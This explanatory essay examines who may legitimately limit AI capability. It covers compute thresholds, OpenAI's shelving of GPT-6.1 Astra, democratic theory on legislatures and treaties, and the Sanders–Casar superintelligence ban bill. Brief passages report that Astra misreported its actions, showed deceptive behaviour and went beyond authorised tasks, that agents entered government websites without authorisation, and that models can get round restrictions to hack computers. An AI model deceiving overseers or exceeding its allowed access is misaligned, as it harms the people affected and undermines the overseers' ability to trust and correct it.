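# Who may limit how capable AI becomes: elected bodies, international negotiation and democratic legitimacy

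## What a limit on AI capability is and who decides today

A limit on AI capability is a rule that forbids, caps or slows the building of AI systems above a stated level of ability or training effort. It governs whether or how soon a company may build a system, whereas most AI regulation governs what people may do with a system that already exists, such as whether a bank may use it to score loan applications. As of early December 2026, no US statute or treaty imposes a capability limit, though several bills are pending in Congress and the US and Chinese leaders have exchanged informal commitments. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems in existence or under development, therefore mostly set their own limits.

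In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (quoted in Fortune, 2025). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

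Cooper's question is about who ought to decide, and one answer is that there is nothing wrong with who decides now. When the clip circulated again a year later, Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) argued that it is right that no one elected Amodei or Altman. It said that a legitimate vote can still produce an incompetent decision, that frightened voters would probably stop most advances, and that developers already answer to customers and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. Some of this is hard to dismiss. But the article also says that who holds power, and how far that power reaches, should be decided democratically, and whether a private company may build a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything looks much like that kind of question. Accountability to customers also does little about risks that fall on people who aren't customers.

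### Four kinds of limit

Proposals for capability limits differ mainly in what the person applying the rule has to know.

An outright ban forbids a whole class of system. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that legislative proposals ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch" for risky systems. Whoever imposes a ban has to define the class in advance, because the aim is that nobody ever builds such a system to test. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine roughly as able as a person at most kinds of work). That description would give an inspector little to check a system against. Those who impose a ban must also judge that the danger avoided outweighs the benefits forgone. Amodei, in the September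 interview, opposed a complete ban because it would give up medical cures and because other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. His second objection applies to any limit that one country adopts alone, including milder ones.

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that an international authority oversee any project above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and thought that tracking computing and energy use might make this workable. A compute threshold is convenient because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, and can tell a regulator. Choosing the number is hard because it means guessing which abilities a given amount of training will produce.

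A limit can instead depend on what a system turns out to be able to do. OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous ability in areas such as cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that, on preliminary evidence, an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Whoever decides on this kind of limit must choose the tests, which results count, and what safeguards are good enough once a model reaches the level. The developer has to build at least part of the model before anyone can test it.

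Different companies' tests are hard to compare, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a common scale: perplexity, which the company regards as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a test passage has N word-pieces, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next at each point, then

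perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A score of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The score takes few resources to compute and changes fairly smoothly as models improve, which makes it suitable for a threshold. But it depends on the passage and on how a model splits text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both, and it reveals little about what a model will do with its knowledge. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and would make progress past the first threshold depend chiefly on monitorability, which is how reliably overseers can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

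The remaining kind of limit, often called pacing, restricts the rate of progress without setting a final ceiling. OpenAI also suggested in 2023 that developers might collectively hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. His later framework for legislation, as summarised in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, includes both measures to control the pace of development and limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable ones. Whoever enforces a limit on pace needs a measure of yearly progress that is comparable across companies, and developers have not agreed on one. The enforcer must also judge how fast safeguards are improving, since a slower pace helps only if somebody uses the extra time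 to improve them.

These kinds overlap. OpenAI's November proposal also calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, a ceiling that rises as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. The company gave no number for the ceiling.

### A worked compute estimate

For an ordinary language model, a rule of thumb puts the operations used in training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

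where N here is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, the words or word-pieces in the training text. The six comes from the mechanics of training. To process one token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

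Training a model with 4×10^11 parameters (400 billion) on 1.5×10^13 tokens (15 trillion) of text takes an estimated 6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 set one of 10^26. A developer that crosses either threshold takes on extra duties but may still train the model. The example model is at 3.6 times the lower threshold and well below the higher one. With the same number of parameters, its developer could increase the training text to about 4.2×10^13 tokens before reaching 10^26 operations.

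The formula estimates the number of operations used in training, but models trained with the same number can differ in ability. As methods improve, a given ability takes fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the number needed halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 2.5×10^25 in two years, and a model with that ability could fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26. The formula also covers only the main pass over the training text. It leaves out later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for successful attempts at tasks, and any extra computing used on each answer once the model is in use. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these, N should include only the active parameters, so two models of the same advertised size can have very different operation counts. A small model trained heavily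 on one dangerous subject may be more worrying in that subject than a general model many times larger.

So compute probably works best as a filter to identify which projects should be tested. A lawmaker who wanted a compute threshold to work as a cap would have to keep changing it or give someone else the power to change it.

### Company decisions as the default

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi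 Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the other side of that trade-off, which is that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, as customers presumably want. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases entered government websites without authorisation.

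According to public accounts, OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra itself, and its staff set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names the two bodies that may review such judgements, a Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, neither of which is elected by the public. Governments have only a minor role in these accounts; the US executive branch has intervened in the release of particular models.

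Shelving a model weeks before its launch is expensive, so the episode is fair evidence that a company can restrain itself, but it is less clear that it can keep doing so while others do not. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. When it slowed its training in August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports that Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies and six to twelve months generally separate US models from Chinese ones. On those figures, a company acting alone cannot hold back for long without losing its place.

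The legal scholar Gilad Abiri doubts the intentions would last in any case. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient, and gives the example of advertising. Altman had called it a last resort for OpenAI, but the company announced personalised ads in January 2026.

### Access, consultation and decision

Companies speak of democracy, often using the phrase "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of the phrase: spreading AI's use, its development, its profits, and influence over its governance, which covers decisions about who may use, build and share AI and on what terms. The image-generation company Stability AI, whose motto was "AI by the people, for the people", let anyone download and modify its model, which spreads use and development.

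Seger and colleagues argue that access of this kind has no democratic value of its own and is worth having when the people it affects want it. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs, which would greatly help a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers but which others could easily use to find new toxins. If the public preferred to restrict such a tool, restriction would be the democratic outcome, so they rank governance above the other three meanings. This ranking matters for capability limits because it implies that a rule denying everyone a powerful system can be fully democratic, depending on who made it.

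The public can still have little influence over governance, even when it is consulted. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, to contribute principles for a model's "constitution", the document describing how the model should behave. Researchers then trained a model on the result. According to Abiri, the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and the model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions while performing equally well on language and reasoning. Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026 does not mention the exercise. Abiri objects that the company was free to leave it out, and that publishing a document, however candid, does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs.

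In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist, and that a legitimate process would start with whether to build it. Lovely also predicts that no one would vote to build it if given the chance, but the argument about who should decide does not depend on that prediction. Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In an interview that Lovely quotes, he says he has not yet involved legislatures in Claude's constitution because legislation is too slow. This is a serious difficulty when the technology changes in months, but it is a better argument for designing a faster public process than for leaving the decision with the companies.

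OpenAI has twice accepted that the public should decide the limits on AI. In 2023 it wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026 it wrote that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI did not specify in either text which institution would decide on society's behalf.

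### Elected bodies and international negotiation

A limit on AI capability could plausibly get democratic legitimacy from elected bodies, chiefly legislatures, or from negotiation between governments. Voters choose the members of elected bodies and can remove them. Negotiation can end in an agreement that covers several countries at once.

An elected body can readily answer Cooper, but its laws do not bind foreigners. Seger and colleagues noted that existing democratic structures work only for decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. How much this matters depends on how long a limit would have to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If the lead is the six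 to twelve months that Amodei cites, Chinese developers would catch up within about a year of a purely American halt, unless the United States also slowed them down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that the size of the risk depends on choices made by AI's builders and by the societies that govern it, and Lifland reads the essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably suffice. They disagree about how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. Congress might manage alone if it takes a year, but not if it takes ten.

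International negotiation can produce limits that apply in several countries, but voters have little direct influence over it. Governments commonly bargain in private, and the public sees the text late and has little chance to change it. In 2023 OpenAI outlined an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and whose officials no electorate could vote out. Some of the negotiating governments would not face competitive elections either. Asked in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, Amodei told CBS News that one government could abuse it as easily as one company, and that he would favour some kind of joint oversight by a group of democratically elected governments. Such a group would have a better claim to speak for voters than a company does, but it would exclude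 China, whose developers are the main reason to think that a limit in one country would not hold.

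## What would make such a limit legitimate

A group of democracies that set limits on AI without China would need to justify expecting China, or anyone else outside the group, to respect them. A similar problem arises within those democracies. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, takes democratic legitimacy to rest on arguments that establish a moral duty to obey a collective decision, even for people who would have preferred a different one. A capability limit will always leave some people in that position. A developer that has to abandon a training run loses money, and a patient may lose a treatment that a stronger model would have found.

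### Participation, results and process

Scharpf, a German political scientist, uses Abraham Lincoln's phrases to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government "by the people", means that decisions come from the preferences of those who must obey them. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", means that decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Output legitimacy also requires protection against abuse, such as independent courts, individual rights and ways to stop officials from serving themselves.

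OpenAI may have served the public well when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public had no part in the choice. A referendum that fixed a compute threshold at a round number, without technical advice, would give the public a say but serve it poorly.

Participation also leaves open how many votes should be needed to adopt a limit. Scharpf grants that consensus does very well on input legitimacy, since people who have agreed to something cannot complain that it wrongs them, but the search for agreement can prevent any effective solution. Majority rule gets more done, but it requires a reason why the losers should obey. Scharpf argues that the majority must give weight to the minority's welfare, and that people will trust it to do so only if they share a sense of belonging together. Americans and Chinese share little of that sense, so a world majority vote on AI might produce a strong limit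 that the losers saw no reason to accept. A unanimity rule would respect everyone's consent but let any one government block the limit. Drafters of voting rules for an AI treaty have to choose between these faults or find a compromise.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt judges the work of governing between the vote and the result by what she calls throughput legitimacy, meaning whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. Strong participation can partly make up for mediocre results, and good results for weak participation, but she doubts that a good process can make up for the lack of either. A corrupt or biased process, however, discredits both. Suppose Congress passed a popular and effective cap on training, and the public then learned that one company had privately drafted the exemptions. People would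 start to doubt that the cap expressed the public's wishes or that Congress had put the threshold in the right place.

Schmidt was writing about the European Union, where citizens participate mostly in national politics while much of the governing happens at the European level. An international AI agency would probably have the same split, with people voting in national elections and the agency carrying out inspections.

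### Equality, many minds and service

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, gives a reason for democracy that does not depend on its results. People disagree about justice, and each has an interest in having their own judgement respected. He concludes that a society should treat its members as equals in a way each of them can see, which he calls public equality. An equal vote does this because anyone can check that votes count the same. People have no comparable way to check a company's promise to weigh everyone's interests equally, even if the promise is sincere.

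The same principle limits what a majority may do. Christiano argues that a democratic assembly loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic rights, liberal rights such as freedom of expression and privacy, or a basic economic minimum. A cap on large training runs doesn't obviously infringe any of these, but enforcing it by reading everybody's private messages would infringe privacy. He also thinks an assembly has no authority over a persistent minority, a sizeable group that almost never gets its way, because such a group has no real means of affecting the law.

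Some theorists defend democracy on the ground that it tends to get things right. Hélène Landemore is the best known of them, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises her claim as follows: people who think differently and deliberate together outperform individual experts, however able. An older result, Condorcet's jury theorem, gives part of the intuition. If three voters each have a probability of 0.6 of choosing the right answer out of two, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

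0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With 101 such voters, the probability is about 0.98. The diversity Landemore emphasizes matters because people with different experience are less likely to make the same mistake. A capability limit involves engineering, war, medicine and employment, and no expert knows all four fields well.

But a majority is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter has only a 0.4 probability of being right, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 2% of the time. Deliberation also cannot supply facts that developers keep secret, and frontier AI developers keep many. The epistemic case is therefore partly a case for making companies disclose what they know before anyone votes.

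Knowing best what to do does not give someone the right to make others do it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". This applies to AI companies, whose strongest argument for deciding the limit themselves is that they understand the systems better than legislators do.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, leaves more room for experts. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. A developer already has reason not to release a model that would help someone make a pathogen. If a regulator with better test data judges that risk more reliably than the developer does, the developer should follow the regulator, whether or not anyone elected it. This authority is limited to subjects the regulator judges better, and the same regulator may know nothing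 useful about employment. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, calls laws that a state makes and enforces but that do not morally bind everyone they address "authority gaps". He suggests that a democratic state may have fewer such gaps, if a law's democratic origin can sometimes create a duty to obey it.

Raz's test requires people to be able to judge how well the authority performs, which is hard to do for AI. A regulator can build a record on ordinary harms, such as fraud, but not on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. It would have to earn trust through smaller cases and hope that the skill carries over.

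### Everyone affected

All these arguments assume that somebody has already settled who "the people" are. Suppose Congress forbids anyone in the United States to train a model with more than 10^27 operations. The law restrains American firms, but it changes the risks and benefits of AI for people everywhere.

In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) prefers the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He rejects the view that history determines who belongs to the decision-making group and democracy begins only afterwards. Under that view, a community of men could declare itself the people, and denying the vote to women or to the working class would not be undemocratic.

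Goodin's version includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. He needs this breadth to avoid circularity. If only those affected by the actual decision may vote, nobody can say who the voters are until the vote is over. For example, a lax rule followed by a disaster would affect everybody, whereas a mild cap that worked might affect only some firms and their customers. His wording removes the circularity but leads to a worldwide electorate for almost every decision.

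Goodin regards the extra voters as harmless because, he argues, people with nothing at stake would vote at random and so make no difference to the outcome. But random votes cancel out only on average. A million people tossing coins would typically shift the margin by about a thousand votes (the square root of a million), which is enough to decide a close contest. Goodin also concedes that his argument fails if the unaffected do not vote at random, and people with little at stake may well vote out of national loyalty or dislike of a company.

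An alternative is to give people more votes the more they have at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the particular decision affects that person's interests. This is especially hard to apply to AI because people disagree about how large the danger is. If advanced AI could kill everyone, then everyone has an enormous stake in the decision. If the danger is mostly to jobs, translators and programmers have far more at stake than farmers do. Whoever assigned the weights would have to choose between such views, and would largely decide the question by doing so.

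In a chapter of *Empowering Affected Interests* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin argues that a territorial electorate used to be a fair approximation to the people who mattered, because neighbours affected one another more often, more deeply and in more parts of life than strangers did. He thinks globalisation has made it a poor approximation. An AI model that users anywhere can reach within seconds makes it poorer still. As a more practical alternative to a world vote on everything, Goodin suggests that distant people could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems give a shared government authority over some subjects and leave the rest to their members. Limits on frontier AI would be a natural candidate for such a vote.

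The principle need not mean a vote. Fung and Gray state it as a claim to influence a decision, which a formal right to be heard might satisfy. Christiano thinks that for now people abroad should have their say through negotiation between governments, provided the governments really represent them and none takes unfair advantage of another. He thinks equal votes are most clearly just in what he calls a common world, where nearly all of people's fundamental interests depend on one another. Most modern states come close to this, but the world as a whole does not. Superintelligence might tie people's survival together but little else in their lives, which would support a shared decision on that matter but probably not a world government.

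### Everyone bound

The all-subjected principle gives a vote to everyone a law would bind. Its appeal is self-government, the idea that people who must obey a rule should share in making it. It also seems to fit existing electorates better than a principle that would let the whole world vote in American elections.

The principle matches the actual American electorate less closely than it seems to, because the result depends on what it means for a law to bind someone. On a narrow reading, the imaginary statute binds only those able to cross the threshold, in practice a handful of companies, so the principle would leave the decision to the firms that Congress wanted to restrain. On the widest reading, the statute binds every person on Earth, since each of them has a duty not to exceed the threshold if they ever train a model in the United States. To get something like the American electorate,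 one has to read "in the United States" narrowly, so that it excludes foreigners, and the rest of the statute broadly, so that it includes Americans who will never train anything. There is little reason to mix the readings this way except that it gives the familiar answer.

A statute could also bind people abroad, for example by covering foreign firms that train models on American chips. Goodin notes in his chapter in Fung and Gray that states already claim the right to prosecute foreigners for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism against them. The all-subjected principle, too, can therefore apply across borders. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the best way to address its difficulties might be to treat it as part of the all-affected principle, since being bound by a law is one way of being affected by it.

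On the familiar reading, the statute needs the support of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. The all-affected principle gives the other 96% a claim as well.

If the United States and China agreed on the same threshold and each wrote it into law, roughly four-fifths of the people bound by the pact would live in China, where they cannot remove the government in a competitive election. The pact would therefore fall short of the all-subjected principle. It would also fall short of the all-affected principle by leaving out everyone else, because about four-fifths of humanity lives in neither country. An Indian citizen, for example, would bear the risks of a threshold set too high and lose the benefits forgone under one set too low, without having been represented. Negotiators can reduce the exclusion of other countries by admitting more parties or consulting more widely, but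 they can do very little about elections in China.

One way to respect outsiders without giving them a vote is to forbid countries to injure them. Under this approach, any group may govern itself as it likes so long as it doesn't seriously harm others, and outsiders need a vote only where harm is unavoidable. This makes the imaginary statute easier to defend, because Congress hardly needs foreigners' permission to stop American firms from endangering them. A country that permits dangerous training has more to justify. But someone must still decide how much risk counts as harm, and each country is likely to judge the risks it creates leniently.

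### International bodies

Robert Dahl (1999), a leading theorist of democracy, argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* that "they cannot be." He described international organizations as systems of bargaining among bureaucrats, too opaque and too far removed from national politics for citizens to control. He accepted that they could do valuable work, but wanted people to weigh the loss of democratic control against it.

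The concept of democracy does not rule such bodies out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy defines it as collective, binding decision-making with some kind of equality among the participants, and explicitly includes global organisations. Dahl's doubt is stronger as a prediction about large and distant institutions. It applies especially to an AI inspectorate, because much of the work would be technical and governments would want to keep parts of it secret for security reasons.

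In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard less demanding than full democracy. They argued that a global institution can be legitimate if democratic states continue to consent to it, and if it respects the least controversial human rights, provides benefits people would not otherwise have, and sticks to its own stated rules and purposes. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check and contest what it does. An AI inspectorate run by the United States and China could meet several of these conditions, but only one democracy would have consented to it, and it would fail the information condition if its reports went only to the two governments.

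Some political scientists argue that international rules can also strengthen democracy at home by restraining special interests, protecting minorities and improving public debate. An inspectorate that published its test results would give American voters information that only the companies now have, and an international commitment would make it harder for a rich industry to obtain a quiet exemption. Critics reply that international organisations more often do the opposite and reinforce whichever groups already dominate at home. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one occurs depends a good deal on whether the body publishes its findings and whether legislatures can act on them. Even supporters of such institutions accept that if one weakens domestic democracy, its benefits must clearly outweigh the loss.

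The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object that people tend to judge AI governance by its outcomes and neglect the procedures that produce them. They argue that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much of current global AI governance falls short of it. An agreement that prevented a catastrophe would still be worth having, but in their view its success would not by itself show that the people who imposed it had the right to do so. This is a fair warning to anyone who would let a few governments decide for everybody because time is short.

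### Whether to vote on technology at all

All this assumes that the public should have a say in how capable AI becomes. Townhall's article disagrees, and its best argument is that people already decide through the market, where their purchases may show what they want better than their stated opinions do. The article cites a remark often attributed to Henry Ford, that if customers had been asked what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. On this view, a public that cannot picture an invention will undervalue it, and fear will lead it to favor limits.

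The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, makes a related argument from liberty. He thinks a product should obviously be allowed to exist even if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and a quarter don't care. A town that votes on every new building may never let its Muslim minority build a mosque, and he sees the same impulse in the claim that nobody wants AI, when about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. On this view, democracy includes protecting people whose wishes the majority finds pointless or wrong.

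Leaving the decision to the market seems right for most AI products, but a purchase shows only that somebody wants a product at its price. A person may use a chatbot every day and still want developers to stop short of superintelligence, and their purchases won't reflect that. Prices also don't include the full cost of a catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its shareholders have the same financial reason to avoid a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage as one that does $100 trillion.

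The worry about fear is more serious because it concerns the weakest part of the epistemic case for democracy. If voters share a bias, their errors no longer cancel out, and a larger electorate will not help. Still, elected legislatures have long regulated aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, and this has not ended air travel. Voters can also be too hopeful, as can developers whose fortunes depend on the next model. And a capability limit would put only one narrow class of systems to a public decision.

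Masley makes an exception for grave dangers. He thinks people have a democratic claim over risks they never agreed to, including existential ones, much as they should have control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons. Rost reports a stronger version from prominent researchers, who argue that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition. Their reasoning is that it is wrong to expose people to a grave risk they have not accepted, and that superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk, which nobody could avoid by declining to use it.

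Taken literally, though, the argument would let any one person stop any project by refusing consent. People also impose risks on strangers all the time without asking. A system with one chance in 10,000 of killing all eight billion people alive would cause 800,000 deaths in expectation, while road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people worldwide every year. The difference between the two cannot lie only in the expected number of deaths. Survivors of road crashes can vote for lower speed limits, whereas extinction would leave nobody to revise the decision. Drivers and pedestrians also mostly share in the benefits of roads.

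The demand for consent is more reasonable as a demand for a collective decision in which everyone's objections are heard. It also depends on a factual claim about how dangerous the systems are, which many people dispute, and it does not apply to an ordinary chatbot. The liberty argument no longer applies when a product endangers people who have no way to refuse it. Somebody has to decide when that is the case, and developers have too much at stake to make that decision.

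### Future people and decisions that cannot be undone

The people with the most at stake may not exist yet. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised", because no law could let them vote now. Courts appoint guardians for people who cannot speak for themselves, and he considers doing the same for future generations. A guardian needs to know those people's interests and be willing to put them ahead of the guardian's own. This works fairly well for the near future, because parents vote partly with their children in mind. It is harder for people several centuries away, because a guardian could say little about them with confidence except that they would want to exist and to have some control over their lives.

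Reversibility deserves special weight. People can accept losing an ordinary vote partly because they can try again. A legislature can repeal a cap on training next year, but it may be unable to recall a model once people have copied it, or to regain lost control of a system. Rost argues that if a superintelligence held authority, accountability, the power to shut it down and other checks would begin to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to understand and oversee it. If Rost is right, the public has to decide before such a system exists, because it might not be able to afterwards.

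Delay can also do permanent harm, since someone who dies waiting for a cure does not benefit when the legislature lifts the cap. Goodin notes that democracies have good reason to require more than a simple majority for very large decisions, such as changing a constitution. But a supermajority rule favours whatever happens when the vote fails. Requiring two-thirds to approve a limit lets a minority keep development going, while requiring two-thirds to approve development past a limit lets a minority hold it back. The case for requiring two-thirds to go past a limit is strongest when the danger is permanent and waiting mainly delays the benefits.

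### Five tests

No arrangement satisfies all of these theories, and the best arrangement under one sometimes fails under another. But the theories provide five questions to ask of any institution that proposes to limit AI capability.

- Authorisation: who gave the institution its power, and can it overrule the developers? Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade public processes from level 0, where an organisation decides alone, through level 1, where the public only advises, up to level 5, where the public process also governs when and how such decisions are made. A capability limit needs at least level 3, at which the result binds and the organisation cannot veto it.
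- Inclusion: do the people whom the limit binds have a fair share in making it, and do the others whom it affects have some effective way to influence it?
- Accountability: can outsiders find out what the decision-makers did and why, demand an explanation, and remove or penalise them?
- Competence: does the institution have the information and skill to judge the danger, and some protection against both panic and the wishes of the industry?
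- Reversibility: can people correct a mistake, whether the limit turned out too strict or too loose, while correction is still possible?

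## How a legislature would write a capability limit

A statute can pass the test of authorisation more easily than any company policy, because elected members vote for it and courts enforce it against developers. Whether it passes the other tests depends on how it is drafted. Members have to define what they are limiting, decide which projects the rule covers, choose between banning and licensing the work, appoint an enforcer, set penalties and provide for later changes. They can settle each of these points in the statute or leave it to unelected people.

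The most restrictive of the major American bills is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September 2026. They presented it partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, quotes Meta's statement that it would "stop development" and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development" if their systems outpaced their safeguards. The wording matters much more in a statute, because a company cannot reinterpret or withdraw it as it could its own promise.

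### Defining superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, gives two ways for a system to count as superintelligent. The first is that it shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range" of tasks. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

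The comparison with human performance could plausibly have covered models already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI is by definition roughly as able as a person, so there would be a strong case that it "matches" human performance. Even if Brockman was exaggerating, current models translate, write software and solve mathematical problems better than most people do.

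The sponsors narrowed the definition before they introduced the bill. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Matching human performance is no longer enough, which makes it harder to argue that the definition covers today's models.

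Defining superintelligence as outperforming humans at most kinds of mental work leaves open which humans count. Suppose evaluators test a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 85 of them, a typical professional at 55 and the best living expert at 15. The model is superintelligent compared with the average adult or the professional, but not compared with the expert. The result also depends on how the evaluators divide up the work. If they count mathematics as twenty domains and office work as one, a model that is good at mathematics will look far more general than it is.

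The other half of the definition covers a system that could design a pathogen and arrange its release, even if it was poor at everything else. Officials can't directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so they would have to infer it from narrower tests, and they would often disagree about the inference.

The bill also bans systems that don't meet the definition but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to help design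 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason is hostile to the bill, but its main objection, that the bill would outlaw models the leading companies already have, is hard to answer. The sponsors' press release stated that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both traits are on the bill's list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. People could argue about whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the ban on automating research doesn't depend on that word. The trait of deceiving humans, read literally, might also cover a poker program that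 bluffs.

The sponsors may want this result. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as the development of new AI by AI. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. If Congress means to take existing models out of use, members ought to know that when they vote, and the bill should specify how much of each ability is too much. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The current bill uses that term once without defining it, so the skinny bill would need a definition, perhaps based on how much of the research a human still directs.

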